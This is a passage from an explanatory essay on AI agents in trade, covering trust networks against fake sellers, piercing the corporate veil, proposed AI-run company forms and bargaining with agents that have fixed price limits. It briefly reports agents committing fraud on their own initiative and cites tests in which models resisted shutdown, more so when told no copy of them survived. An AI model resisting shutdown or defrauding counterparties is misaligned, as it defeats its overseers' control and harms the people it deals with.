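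The scheme needs an issuer that everyone trusts, so Douceur's argument still applies. It also works only as well as the rule against lending identities. Still, it would solve more of the manufacturer's problem than any puzzle or auction rule, and would remove most of the need for dues.

### AgentValve: limiting the money at risk

Buyers who have no such issuer can limit how much money reaches strangers, however many names the strangers use. Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve does this by adapting an earlier design for online marketplaces. Each participant sets a dollar limit on its trust in particular others, and the limit grows when it pays them and reports a good result. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused trust to cover it.

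Suppose the manufacturer trusts two old suppliers, who trust other firms, and all the honest firms together extend $8,000 of trust to the forty suspicious sellers. Every chain of trust from an honest buyer to one of the forty must include a link from an honest firm to a suspicious seller, so honest buyers can have no more than $8,000 at risk with the forty combined at any one time. The limit stays at $8,000 even if the owner adds ten thousand names and has them trust one another for millions.

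A smart contract tracks the capacity. When the manufacturer pays a $5,000 deposit, the contract reserves $5,000 on every link along the route so that nobody else can use the same trust at the same time. If the manufacturer gives a good report, the contract frees the capacity and creates a direct $5,000 link from the manufacturer to the seller. If the report is neutral, or none arrives by a deadline, the contract only frees the capacity. If the report is bad, the contract permanently removes the capacity. AgentValve doesn't refund the lost deposit, and the firms whose trust supported the payment owe the manufacturer nothing.

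New sellers get their first links from accounts called TrustRoots, which the design assumes are honest. To receive $100 of trust from a TrustRoot, a seller pays a nonrefundable $100 fee. A fraudster therefore pays a dollar for every dollar of starting trust, no matter how many names it uses. These fees are an example of the dues Friedman and Resnick described. They would be steep for an honest valve distributor that wanted to take a $12,000 deposit on its first sale. It would do better to start with small orders and build up trust from satisfied buyers.

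A malicious buyer could try to destroy trust between honest firms by leaving bad reports. But it can only send payments through honest firms after buying from one of them and reporting a good result. If payment chains can have at most H links, each dollar the buyer pays honest sellers lets it destroy at most H − 1 dollars of that trust. In a worst case that Zhang and colleagues constructed with sixteen links, each dollar paid destroyed exactly $15 of trust. On a network based on real payments, the average damage peaked at $3.60 per dollar paid.

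That network came from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 sybils, and the amount at risk did not change. The amount at risk grew 10,000-fold under two simple rules that raised the limit in proportion to the number or value of good reports. This outcome follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works.

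AgentValve let only 50 of 100 sample payments through, using chains of up to ten links and up to eight chains per payment. None of these payments was for more than 0.00494 ether, or about $12. The network had too little trust to carry 44 of the others by any route. With the same settings, AgentValve let every payment through on a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, but nobody knows whether a real market will become that dense. Fees are a smaller obstacle, since a payment between directly linked parties would cost between 4 and 21 cents.

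Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies only to a single moment, so losses can accumulate over time. A seller can behave well until buyers trust it with more. If nobody notices a fraud before the deadline, the seller regains the capacity and can use it again. Valves that take six weeks to arrive would need a longer deadline, and the trust behind the deposit would be unavailable for other purchases in the meantime. A malicious buyer could exploit this by repeatedly reserving capacity to block others.

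### Anduin: reading trust from past payments

AgentValve works only if traders adopt it. Ramji and colleagues at the payments company Circle wanted ratings that a buyer could calculate from past payments. Their system, Anduin, identifies other customers of the buyer's current suppliers and checks where else those customers spend money.

Suppose the manufacturer has paid a foundry $4. Another customer has paid $8 to the same foundry and $8 to an unknown seller, and a third has paid $1 to each. Anduin treats these payments as pipes and can rate the unknown seller in three ways:

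- The plain flow rating is 4, because nothing can exceed what the manufacturer itself has paid the foundry.
- The sum rating is 5, because it treats the two customers separately and adds 4 for one and 1 for the other.
- The amplified rating is 8. It doubles the manufacturer's $4 because two customers connect the foundry with the seller, and lets the bigger customer use all of it.

Sybils that pay only their owner's seller cost the owner little more than the transaction fees. But to affect the manufacturer's ratings, they must also pay the foundry, and the owner doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three methods, a fraudulent seller's rating cannot exceed what its owner has paid to suppliers the buyer already uses, no matter how many sybils make the payments.

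They tested Anduin on 157 days of x402 payments, 66 million in all, worth $6.1 million. They built ratings from 90 days of this record and then looked at 813 buyers who went on to pay an established seller that was new to them. Each buyer had an average of 381 candidates. The table gives the share of buyers whose actual choice the rule had ranked first, and the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own seller at the top, or in the top ten, for all 813:

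| Rule | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of a seller's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Count customers shared with the buyer's suppliers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Add up what those customers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

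The amplified rating predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. This improvement requires no new identities, deposits or reviews. The plain flow rating has the simplest guarantee but is a poor guide because it gives many sellers the same score.

The attack costs are still low in absolute terms. The $8,259 is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent, but an attacker can target a single buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place on that buyer's list would cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that. A fraudster who hoped to collect $60,000 in valve deposits would pay several times as much. The true cost may be lower still, because the calculation treats money paid to honest suppliers as lost, even though the attacker receives goods or services in return and may be able to use or resell them.

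The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's existing suppliers and has never sold anything to an honest customer. A patient fraudster could break either assumption by running a decent small business for a few months. Anduin records whether a customer paid, not whether they were satisfied, so a victim's payment raises the fraudster's rating just as a happy customer's would. Counting the separate days on which a customer paid should help, because people seldom return to a seller who cheated them. It also raised the share of correct first choices to 25.5 per cent. Ramji and colleagues left the day count out of their cost estimates because they could not put a price on an attacker's waiting time.

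Anduin would probably do little to help the pump manufacturer find valves. All fifty sellers are less than a month old, and any that have not yet sold to a customer of the manufacturer's existing suppliers would have no rating. A buyer that has never paid anyone gets no ratings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start from a curated list of approved sellers, which means trusting whoever draws up the list.

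## Reaching the owner behind a shell company or agent

AgentValve and Anduin limit how much a buyer can lose to strangers, but neither recovers a lost deposit. The buyer usually has to sue to get one back, and the seller may be a company with only $500 in the bank. Suppose the pump manufacturer pays a $12,000 deposit to each of four companies, none of them delivers, and an investigator traces all four to one man who owns a house and a boat. Whether the manufacturer can collect from him depends largely on company law.

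### Why courts usually respect a shell

In law a company is a person separate from its owners. It signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, so the owners ordinarily lose no more than they invested. The owner of the four companies therefore owes the manufacturer none of their $48,000 debt. This rule is called limited liability. Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, cite a historian's finding that truly limited liability was far from normal in America even in 1900.

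Defenders of the rule usually argue that people would be afraid to invest without it. Anyone who bought a few shares in a railway could lose their home if the railway failed, so they would have to watch the managers and the wealth of the other shareholders. Lenders who dislike the rule can charge more, refuse to lend, or ask the owner for a personal guarantee. New York's highest court accepted in 1955 that people may form a company specifically to escape personal liability, so owning a shell is not in itself an offence.

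The defence works less well for people who never chose to deal with the company. A pedestrian hit by the company's van had no chance to ask for a guarantee first, as a bank could. The pump manufacturer is more like the bank, because its agent could have asked what the four companies owned before paying them.

Limited liability also protects owners only from the company's debts, not from liability for their own wrongs. If the man ordered his agents to take deposits and never ship, he committed fraud himself, and the manufacturer can sue him without asking a court to disregard his companies. Arbel and colleagues make the same point about people who instruct an AI system to do wrong. Recovery is harder if the business failed, the buyer can't prove what the owner knew, or an agent cheated on its own initiative. The buyer then needs veil piercing, in which a court makes the owners pay the company's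 debts despite limited liability.

### Ten companies with two taxis each

American courts look mainly at whether the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no separate existence, whether the company had far too little money for its business, whether the owner mixed its assets with his own, and whether he used it to deceive anyone. Many courts also ask whether the company held meetings and kept proper records. Macey and Mitts show how confused these lists of factors have become, with some courts counting a failure to pay dividends in favour of piercing and others counting the payment of dividends.

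*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) is the standard case on thinly capitalized companies. A taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York. The company that owned it had two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. William Carlton held shares in ten such companies. According to Walkovszky, they shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garage, and were really one business.

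The court refused to hold Carlton liable on those allegations. If the ten companies were one business, Walkovszky might have a claim on the assets of the whole fleet. To reach Carlton's own money, he had to show that Carlton ran the business as an individual, for example by moving personal funds in and out of the companies as he liked. Carrying the minimum insurance was legal, and the majority thought the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that the owners had deliberately kept the companies poor because they knew taxis would injure people. Walkovszky later rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton ran the business personally, and the courts let that version proceed.

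The forty valve sellers resemble Carlton's fleet. If a court treated them as one business, the manufacturer could claim against all forty, but they have only $500 each, or $20,000 in total, toward a debt of $48,000.

AI agents also weaken some of the traditional signs of abuse. People who run many companies from home tend to skip the meetings and pay one company's bills from another's account. An agent can write minutes and keep clean, separate ledgers for forty companies at almost no cost. The owner's companies might then look better run than the business of an honest distributor who keeps the books in their spare time.

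### When the company came first

English courts pierce the veil much less often, and ask what the owner used the company for. *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013) arose from the divorce of Michael Prest, an oil trader whose companies owned several houses. A judge had ordered the companies to transfer houses to his wife, Yasmin, towards her £17.5 million award.

In the Supreme Court, Lord Sumption separated two situations that judges had often confused. In concealment, a company hides who is really acting, and a court can identify that person from the facts without piercing the veil. In evasion, a person who already has a legal duty deliberately puts a company in the way to stop anyone enforcing that duty. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), for example, Lipman agreed to sell some land, changed his mind, and transferred it to a company he controlled. The court ordered him and the company to complete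 the sale.

Prest had put the houses into companies long before his marriage broke down, so he was not evading any duty to his wife. She won them anyway, because the court inferred that the houses had been his all along and that the companies held them on trust for him.

On this approach, timing matters a great deal. An owner who sets up forty shells before taking any orders isn't evading a duty, because he doesn't owe one to any buyer yet. He is evading one if he moves the deposits into a forty-first company after a buyer wins a judgment. A buyer in the first situation would have to prove fraud or show that the money in the shells was really the owner's.

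### What the judgments add up to

Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), the first large count of American cases, covered about 1,600 decisions and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them. They did so more often in contract cases (42 per cent) than in cases about injuries and other wrongs (31 per cent). This is surprising, since people who sign contracts, unlike accident victims, can protect themselves. The difference is probably because contract disputes more often involve lies about who would pay. Courts pierced the veil in about nine in ten cases where they found misrepresentation, and in nearly three in four where they found thin capital.

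Macey and Mitts doubt that thin capital has much to do with whether courts pierce the corporate veil. They argue that courts pierce it for three reasons: to carry out the purpose of a statute, to deal with owners who misled people into giving the company credit, and to stop owners from favouring themselves or particular creditors when a company is failing. They found no case in which a court pierced the veil solely because a company had too little capital. Legislatures let people form companies with almost no money, so it would be odd for judges to punish them for doing so.

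To test this, they classified 1,000 opinions by hand, then trained a program on their wording to classify 8,380 more. Thin capital was a particularly poor predictor of the result. But the program's classifications matched the human ones only 76.6 per cent of the time.

Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh repeated the exercise with newer models and summarised the results in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*. They also classified 1,000 opinions by hand, then used an updated version of the older program together with the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to predict the outcomes of 16,202 others. The two together agreed with the human classifications more often than Macey and Mitts's program had. In this larger set, thin capital and neglected formalities did matter, but combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any traditional factor by itself.

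The two findings conflict less than they seem. Courts may never pierce for thin capital alone, but may be more willing to pierce when a company that misled its creditors was also thinly capitalized. Barnard and Oh's result on combinations fits that reading. Still, one study found thin capital to be a poor predictor and the other found it important, and they can't both be right. The newer study deserves somewhat more weight because it has a better classifier and a larger sample.

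Neither method can show why a judge reached a decision. Judges write opinions to justify results, and one who has decided to pierce the corporate veil because of a lie may add that the company was short of money. Barnard and Oh estimate that their hand classifications were about 90 per cent accurate, partly by checking cases where two machine classifiers agreed with each other but not with the hand classification. One classifier takes the other's predictions as an input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Barnard and Oh suggest by calling them independent.

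Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?*, read over 300 recent decisions that allowed piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners deceived creditors or drained the company's assets. That is a fairly lenient test, and a study of only successful claims can't show how often claims succeed. Still, the result suggests that a cheated buyer should look for lies and missing money before arguing that the company had too little capital.

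The 40 per cent rate is a poor guide to a buyer's chances. It covers only cases that reached a written decision, leaving out those that settled or were never brought because the owner was untraceable or the sum too small. If the manufacturer had a 40 per cent chance of winning, its $48,000 claim would be worth $19,200 before legal costs. A buyer that lost one $12,000 deposit would have a claim worth $4,800, which a lawyer's fees for a few days' work would use up.

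### Companies that close and reopen

Some owners escape their debts by abandoning the company. Suppose a building firm owes $300,000 in wages, taxes and suppliers' bills. Its director forms a second firm, sells it the vans and tools for a fraction of their value, and closes the first. The second firm keeps the customers, and the creditors divide what little is left in the first. Australians call this phoenix activity. It is legal to rescue a failed business by selling it to a new company at a fair price, but illegal to transfer the business to avoid paying creditors. The consultancy PwC estimated in 2018 that illegal phoenix activity had cost Australia between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in one year.

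Creditors can sometimes recover assets that a company gave away or sold too cheaply. AI agents make this harder because the most valuable asset may be software. The owner of a failed sales company can run a copy of its agent in a new company, possibly within minutes, and leave the original in place. A liquidator could argue that the old company owned the rights to the software, but nothing would be visibly missing.

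Britain restricts directors of an insolvent company from reusing its name, or a similar one, for five years. That protects customers who would mistake the new firm for the old one, but it doesn't hinder an owner who wants a new name anyway.

Australia instead tracks individual directors. Since November 2021, they have had to prove their identity and obtain a director ID, a number they keep for life, whichever companies they direct. Before that, one person could appear on the register under several spellings, and a false name could pass unnoticed. An investigator can now use the number to find, for example, everyone who directed six failed companies in four years.

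The results are hard to judge. Whether phoenixing is illegal depends on what the director intended, and PwC's high estimate was nearly twice its low one, so a moderate improvement would be difficult to detect. The government also planned to use the numbers in a rebuilt company register, but it cancelled that project in 2023 after a review put the likely cost as high as A$2.8 billion. A director with a bad history can still pay somebody else to take the post. The scheme's useful feature for AI agents is that the number stays with a person from one company to the next, whereas a number attached to the agent or its company would disappear with it.

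### Companies without an owner

All these remedies work only if there is an owner to find. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that American law already lets people create a company without one. The founder forms a limited liability company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns. The company keeps its bank account and contracts, but no human owns or manages it.

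Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thought a carefully written agreement could prevent this in some states, and critics replied that courts would not allow it. Two companies that owned each other might also satisfy a rule that each must have a member.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. A company can hide the fact that software controls it, and American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. If one government tightened its rules, the company could move to another, and governments that earn money from registrations have a reason to welcome it.

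The warning about competition between governments is persuasive, but the prediction about crime is less so, at least for ordinary commerce. A fraudster normally wants to spend the money and must keep some way of getting it out, which leaves a trail to follow. Someone who released an agent out of malice or ideology, or who lost track of it, might leave no trail. A buyer is therefore much more likely to meet a seller with a hidden owner than one with no owner, though the two may look the same from the outside.

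### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to run companies anyway and want the law to create a suitable form for those companies. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Humans would own it, and the AI systems running it would sign its dealings with a private key. The other side would check the signature against a public key in a national registry. Anything an AI system signed with the private key would count as the A-corp's own act. The company couldn't escape a contract by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent.

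The A-corp is meant to provide both thin identity, which links an agent's act to a human, and thick identity, which picks out a stable agent with goals of its own. It provides thin identity fairly directly, since every A-corp must disclose its owners and publicly record any change.

Thick identity matters when owners can't control what their agents do. If an agent invents a fraud that nobody asked for and its owner could not have prevented, punishing the owner deters nothing. The law would have to deter the agent itself, which is possible only if the agent has something to lose. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents need computing power to do anything, and that computing power costs money. If an agent can hold money only through an A-corp, a court that takes the A-corp's money makes it harder for the agent to achieve its goals, whatever they are. The argument doesn't require the agent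 to be conscious or to fear anything.

The law would not have to determine which AI systems belong together. Suppose one copy of Claude holds an A-corp's main key and has orders to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, with orders to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access to the funds. The first has good reason to refuse, or to let the second only compare taxi prices. It would share full control only with systems it expected to use the money as it would. An A-corp that gave its key to systems with opposing aims would soon waste its money and fail. Over time, each surviving A-corp should therefore behave like one agent with consistent goals.

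This approach avoids a difficult philosophical problem, but it works only for agents that will need money later. An agent created to close one sale and then shut down has no use for next month's computing budget, so a later fine has no effect on it. It may also have copies elsewhere that pursue the same goal. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by the research group Palisade in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that no other copy of them existed. They conclude that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. If so, taking one A-corp's money would be a weak threat to an agent whose copies controlled thirty-nine others.

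Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, partly to encourage people to use them, and rely on veil piercing to deal with abuses. They write that courts can hold owners liable when an A-corp has too little capital. Both *Walkovszky* and the work of Macey and Mitts suggest that courts rarely do this for thin capital alone. Arbel and colleagues want judges to be stricter with A-corps than they have been with ordinary companies, so their safeguard depends partly on a change in the law that hasn't happened yet. They would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

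### Would costs stop agents from multiplying companies?

Arbel and colleagues respond in a footnote to the objection that an owner could set up a new A-corp for every agent. They argue that each A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and that splitting a business into many companies would make it harder to run. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

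The valve order gives a rough test of the first point. Five orders go to sellers chosen at random, with a $12,000 deposit for each. An owner with one name among eleven sellers would expect 5/11 of an order, or about $5,455 in deposits. With forty names among fifty, he would expect four orders, or $48,000. The thirty-nine extra names therefore bring in

(48,000 − 5,455) / 39 ≈ $1,091 each

from a single buyer. State fees for forming an ordinary Delaware limited liability company have been roughly $100. Registration would have to cost about eleven times as much to make the extra names unprofitable, and more still if the owner used them on a second buyer. Few small businesses would welcome a fee of that size.

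The AT&T comparison is convincing for a company that wants customers to recognise it and has no plan to default. Businesses that expect large claims behave differently. Carlton divided twenty taxis among ten companies while apparently running them from one garage, and shipowners routinely put each vessel in a separate company. They could split the ownership without splitting the work. This would be even easier with A-corps, because the design lets one A-corp grant powers to another, so a single AI manager could run all forty.

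Public ownership records would work better than relying on the cost of creating A-corps. If the registry showed that forty A-corps had one owner, the buyer could treat them as one seller, however little they had cost to create. But Arbel and colleagues also write that an A-corp's credential need not reveal its human principal to the other side in ordinary dealings, and compare it to a credit card, whose issuer keeps the link to the customer. Letting the buyer's agent look up the owner would expose people with good reasons for privacy, but without that lookup, forty A-corps would still look like forty sellers. The registry could do what a marketplace can and publish how many other A-corps share an owner without naming the owner.

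The proposal would do more for the buyer after a fraud, when an investigator could follow the signatures from a broken order to an A-corp and from there to a person. Arbel and colleagues think market demand alone won't bring this about, since some traders prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require public-facing agents to use A-corps and require businesses to check the credentials, perhaps by making businesses that fail to check share liability for the harm.

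### Making the agent hold capital

If nobody can reach an agent's owner, the agent or its company could hold money that victims can claim. In 1996 Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing registry" that would certify intelligent programs for a premium based on their risk, and pay for the damage they did. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and compensation funds for robots and, in the longer run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated ones. A registration number would have let anyone dealing with a robot look up its fund and the limits of its liability. The Commission did not take up electronic personhood.

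How much capital would be enough depends on what the agent could gain by cheating and how likely the victim is to collect. If an owner can take G out of the company before anyone sues, and victims manage to claim the capital K with probability q, cheating doesn't pay when

qK ≥ G

For a $12,000 deposit and a 50% chance of recovery, K must be at least $24,000. Sellers would have to lock up at least twice the deposit, which a new distributor might not be able to afford.

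A fixed sum also protects customers less as the business grows. German law requires a founder to commit €25,000 to an ordinary private limited company, a GmbH, but the company may spend the money on its business, so it may be gone when a creditor sues. If a company with $25,000 took forty deposits of $12,000 and then failed, it would owe its customers $480,000, and they would get back about five cents on the dollar. The requirement would have to rise with what the company owed, as it does for banks, and somebody would have to check it continually. Checking might be easier for agents than for human firms, because a registry that already approved each agent's authority to sign could refuse to approve another deposit until the company had added more money.

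One insurer can cover many agents without setting aside the full amount for each. The insurer also has a reason to find out who is behind an agent and what the agent has done before, and is better placed to do so than a buyer with an hour to choose a valve seller. But insurers often refuse to cover deliberate fraud by the policyholder, which is the valve buyer's biggest worry. To cover fraud, a policy would have to pay the customer first and leave the insurer to pursue the owner.

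### Argentina and Delaware

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to overhaul the country's companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. It would allow companies run by algorithms and AI systems. Article 14 would require such a company to state in its charter that it is automated and to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents caused.

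In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support making the company pay but object that a victim must first find out whose agent did the damage. The bill has no registry of agents' keys and no duty to disclose the real owners, so in their words it provides "a label, not a leash". The historian Yuval Noah Harari has attacked the whole idea, warning that corporate personhood would give AI systems a master key to the financial and political system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents are entering that system anyway, and that registration would at least make them visible.

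Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections in the Senate to the reform over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The government's allies revived the debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). On 19 August the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee, which had called another hearing for the following week, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). Two provincial officials told the committee that the reform would intrude on the provinces' powers. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, combines automated companies with rules on human responsibility and on identifying real owners, which would fill part of the gap.

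Delaware's proposal is narrower and has stronger safeguards. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, to the public in July. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the scheme and that John Nay's company, Norm Ai, is building it.

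The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a 30-month trial. Each AIC would have a single owner, which must be a Delaware company or other organisation, not an individual. The applicant would have to prove that it and the AIC had adequate capital, disclose its key staff's criminal convictions and past judgments against them, and show that it could shut the agent down. It would also have to explain how it would meet its obligations to customers if the trial ended early. A committee of officials and appointees would decide on each application, and applicants would have to apply separately for each use of AI they wanted to test. This process would do far more than a $100 fee to stop an owner from creating forty AICs.

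The draft helps some customers more than others. It defines a "counterparty" as an entity and excludes individuals, so the promises about winding down cover the pump manufacturer but, read literally, not a person who buys from an AIC. Disputes over the AIC's transactions would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which is inconvenient for a customer abroad with a small claim. Committee members would have to keep applicants' records confidential, so a customer might not be able to see the proof of capital.

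The drafters and some lawyers also disagree about whether the AIC would protect its owners from liability. Its principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part was to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that the legal scholar Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would protect its owners. An owner who negligently released a dangerous agent could be liable for that negligence whatever form the company took, and under the draft, participants are not immune from civil damages.

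Spotlight Delaware reported in June that legislators were likely to receive the bill in 2027. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC part of ordinary law if it works in the trial, and has pointed to the fees it would bring in. Delaware already gets about a third of its revenue, more than $2 billion, from taxes and fees on the companies registered there. If AICs became as easy to form as Delaware's other companies, the state would earn more from an owner who formed forty than from an owner who formed one.

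## Judging whether a counterparty was made to extract concessions

A selling agent's maker may have built it to overcharge even if it delivers every valve on time, pays its debts and trades under a single name. Suppose the agent tells the pump manufacturer that it will not go below $20 a valve and that nobody can change this. Each valve may cost $19 to make, or the owner may have given the agent an unbreakable limit because buyers tend to give way to sellers who can't lower their price. The manufacturer hears the same refusal in both cases but has good reason to respond differently.

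If there were plenty of independent sellers, the manufacturer could buy from the cheapest without considering whether a seller's agent was made to extract concessions. That doesn't work when only one seller has the goods, or when forty sellers that look independent have the same owner.

### How a proxy that cannot yield wins a better price

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained why a bargainer can gain by losing the freedom to give way. A man who values a house at $20,000 wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes a legally binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

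Using an agent can commit a buyer to a maximum price, as the bet does. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then cannot meet again for several months. This works if the instructions are hard to change and the seller can see that they are. AI agents suit the tactic well, because an owner can write a limit into the program, start the agent and stop answering messages.

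Schelling also noticed that the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, she sells for $16,000 and the third party gets nothing. The bet therefore just moves the bargaining to the third party, and it helps the buyer only if they are hard to reach. This gives the owner of an AI agent another reason to hide, because a buyer who can't reach the owner has to bargain with the agent.

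The tactic fails if both sides use it at once. Schelling imagines a buyer and seller who bargain by letter and are bound by their offers as soon as they sign them. The buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller's letter, signed at $19,000, is still in the post. They cannot trade, although both would have preferred either price to no sale.

### Whether the other side must see the instructions

In economics, strategic delegation means choosing an agent, or an agent's instructions, to influence the other side. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games where players use agents whose contracts everybody knows. They proved that the right contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome the game's only equilibrium of a standard kind. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. In a sale, many different prices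 are Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't show who will get the better deal. Visible instructions can help people cooperate as well as help one side exploit the other.

Secret instructions are less useful. An owner would like buyers to believe its agent will never sell below 9, while privately telling the agent to take any profitable offer. Buyers can work this out, so they have little reason to believe the limit. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. His argument assumes that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing an agent.

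Katz expected these conditions to fail usually. A rule the owner wrote for some other reason can then bind the agent as a side effect. For example, a shop might forbid its AI agent to give discounts because customers kept talking it into absurd ones, and so make it a tough bargainer without meaning to.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, studied the case where the other side can see that it faces a delegate but can't see the contract. In their example, two players divide $6, and the first can offer the second either $1 or $5 and keep the rest. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who plays in person will accept $1, so the first player offers $1. But the second player can instead hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and the weak one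 pays for accepting either offer.

A proposer who could read a tough contract would offer $5. If he can't read it, he should still offer $5 when he thinks the contract is more than 80 per cent likely to be tough, because the low offer would then earn him less than 0.2 × $5 = $1 on average. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should be confident the contract is tough, because nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts $1 when they could accept $1 themselves for free.

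This inference depends on delegates being expensive. People use AI agents because they are cheap and convenient, so the presence of one reveals almost nothing about its instructions. An owner who wants to profit from a limit will usually have to prove it exists, for instance by putting it in a smart contract that rejects lower payments.

### One price from two kinds of seller

Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and the agent for the only seller will not go below 9. If the good costs the seller 8, the sale creates a gain of 10 − 8 = 2. A price of 9 gives each side 1, so the buyer should pay it.

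Now suppose the good costs the maker nothing, and the maker installed the limit to get a higher price. The total gain from a sale is 10, so an even split would mean a price of 5. At a price of 9, the maker gets nine-tenths of the gain. A buyer who always pays 9 gains 1 each time and gives every maker a reason to install the same limit. If the buyer always refuses, neither side gains anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the risks of AI, proposed a rule between these extremes. The buyer accepts the unfair price at random, just rarely enough that asking for it doesn't pay. If the buyer accepts with probability p, the maker expects 9p. It could have had 5 by asking the fair price, so the limit gains it nothing if

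9p < 5, or p < 5/9

A buyer who accepts slightly less often than five times in nine gets about 0.56 on average. That is better than the zero from always refusing, and the maker still does slightly worse than it would have done at a price of 5. More generally, if the maker's cost is c, the fair price is F and the price it demands is P, the buyer should accept with a probability just under

(F − c) / (P − c)

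If a maker has no costs and asks for 6 instead of 5, it will succeed nearly five times in six, so small disagreements about fairness rarely prevent a sale. For the seller with a cost of 8, the formula gives (9 − 8) / (9 − 8) = 1, and the buyer can always accept because the price is fair.

Splitting the gain evenly is a convention, and a maker that spent years designing the product could reasonably claim more than half. The rule works with other standards of fairness, but the buyer has to choose one.

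The rule also works only if a refusal is final. Suppose the buyer turns down 9 and then accepts 5 from the same maker. By opening at 9, the maker expects

9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 ≈ 7.2

which is much better than 5. A maker with several names can get the same advantage without lowering its price. If three of its agents each ask for 9 and the buyer decides about each separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (4/9)³, or about 91 per cent, and the maker expects 8.2. The buyer can prevent this by making one random draw for the whole purchase and applying the result to every seller who asks for 9. But it will then sometimes turn away a seller who comes back with a better offer for an honest reason, such as a fall in the price of brass.

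### What the rule costs honest sellers

The buyer often won't know whether it is facing a seller with a cost of 8 or a maker with a cost of 0. If the buyer applies the 5/9 rule to everyone who asks for 9, honest sellers lose four sales in nine. With each lost sale, the buyer and the seller each miss out on a gain of 1.

Whether the buyer comes out ahead depends on how many makers change their price. Let q be the share of sellers who are makers and would drop to 5 because of the rule, and suppose the rest are honest. A buyer who always paid 9 would gain 1 from everybody. Under the rule it gains 5 from each maker and an average of 5/9 from each honest seller, so the rule pays if

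5q + (5/9)(1 − q) > 1

which means q must be more than one in ten. The honest sellers lose whatever q is. The two sides' combined gains also fall, because a lower price only moves money from a maker to the buyer, while a refused sale destroys the gain.

The rule has a perverse result when it works perfectly. Every maker has dropped its price to 5, so every seller who still asks for 9 is honest. The buyer knows this but must keep refusing four in nine of them, because the makers would return to 9 if it stopped.

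Even imperfect evidence about costs would help a great deal. Schelling points out that people can prove the truth about their costs by opening audited books. Suppose an audit clears three in four honest sellers but also wrongly clears one maker in ten. The buyer always pays the sellers the audit clears and pays the others with probability a. The limit gains a maker nothing if

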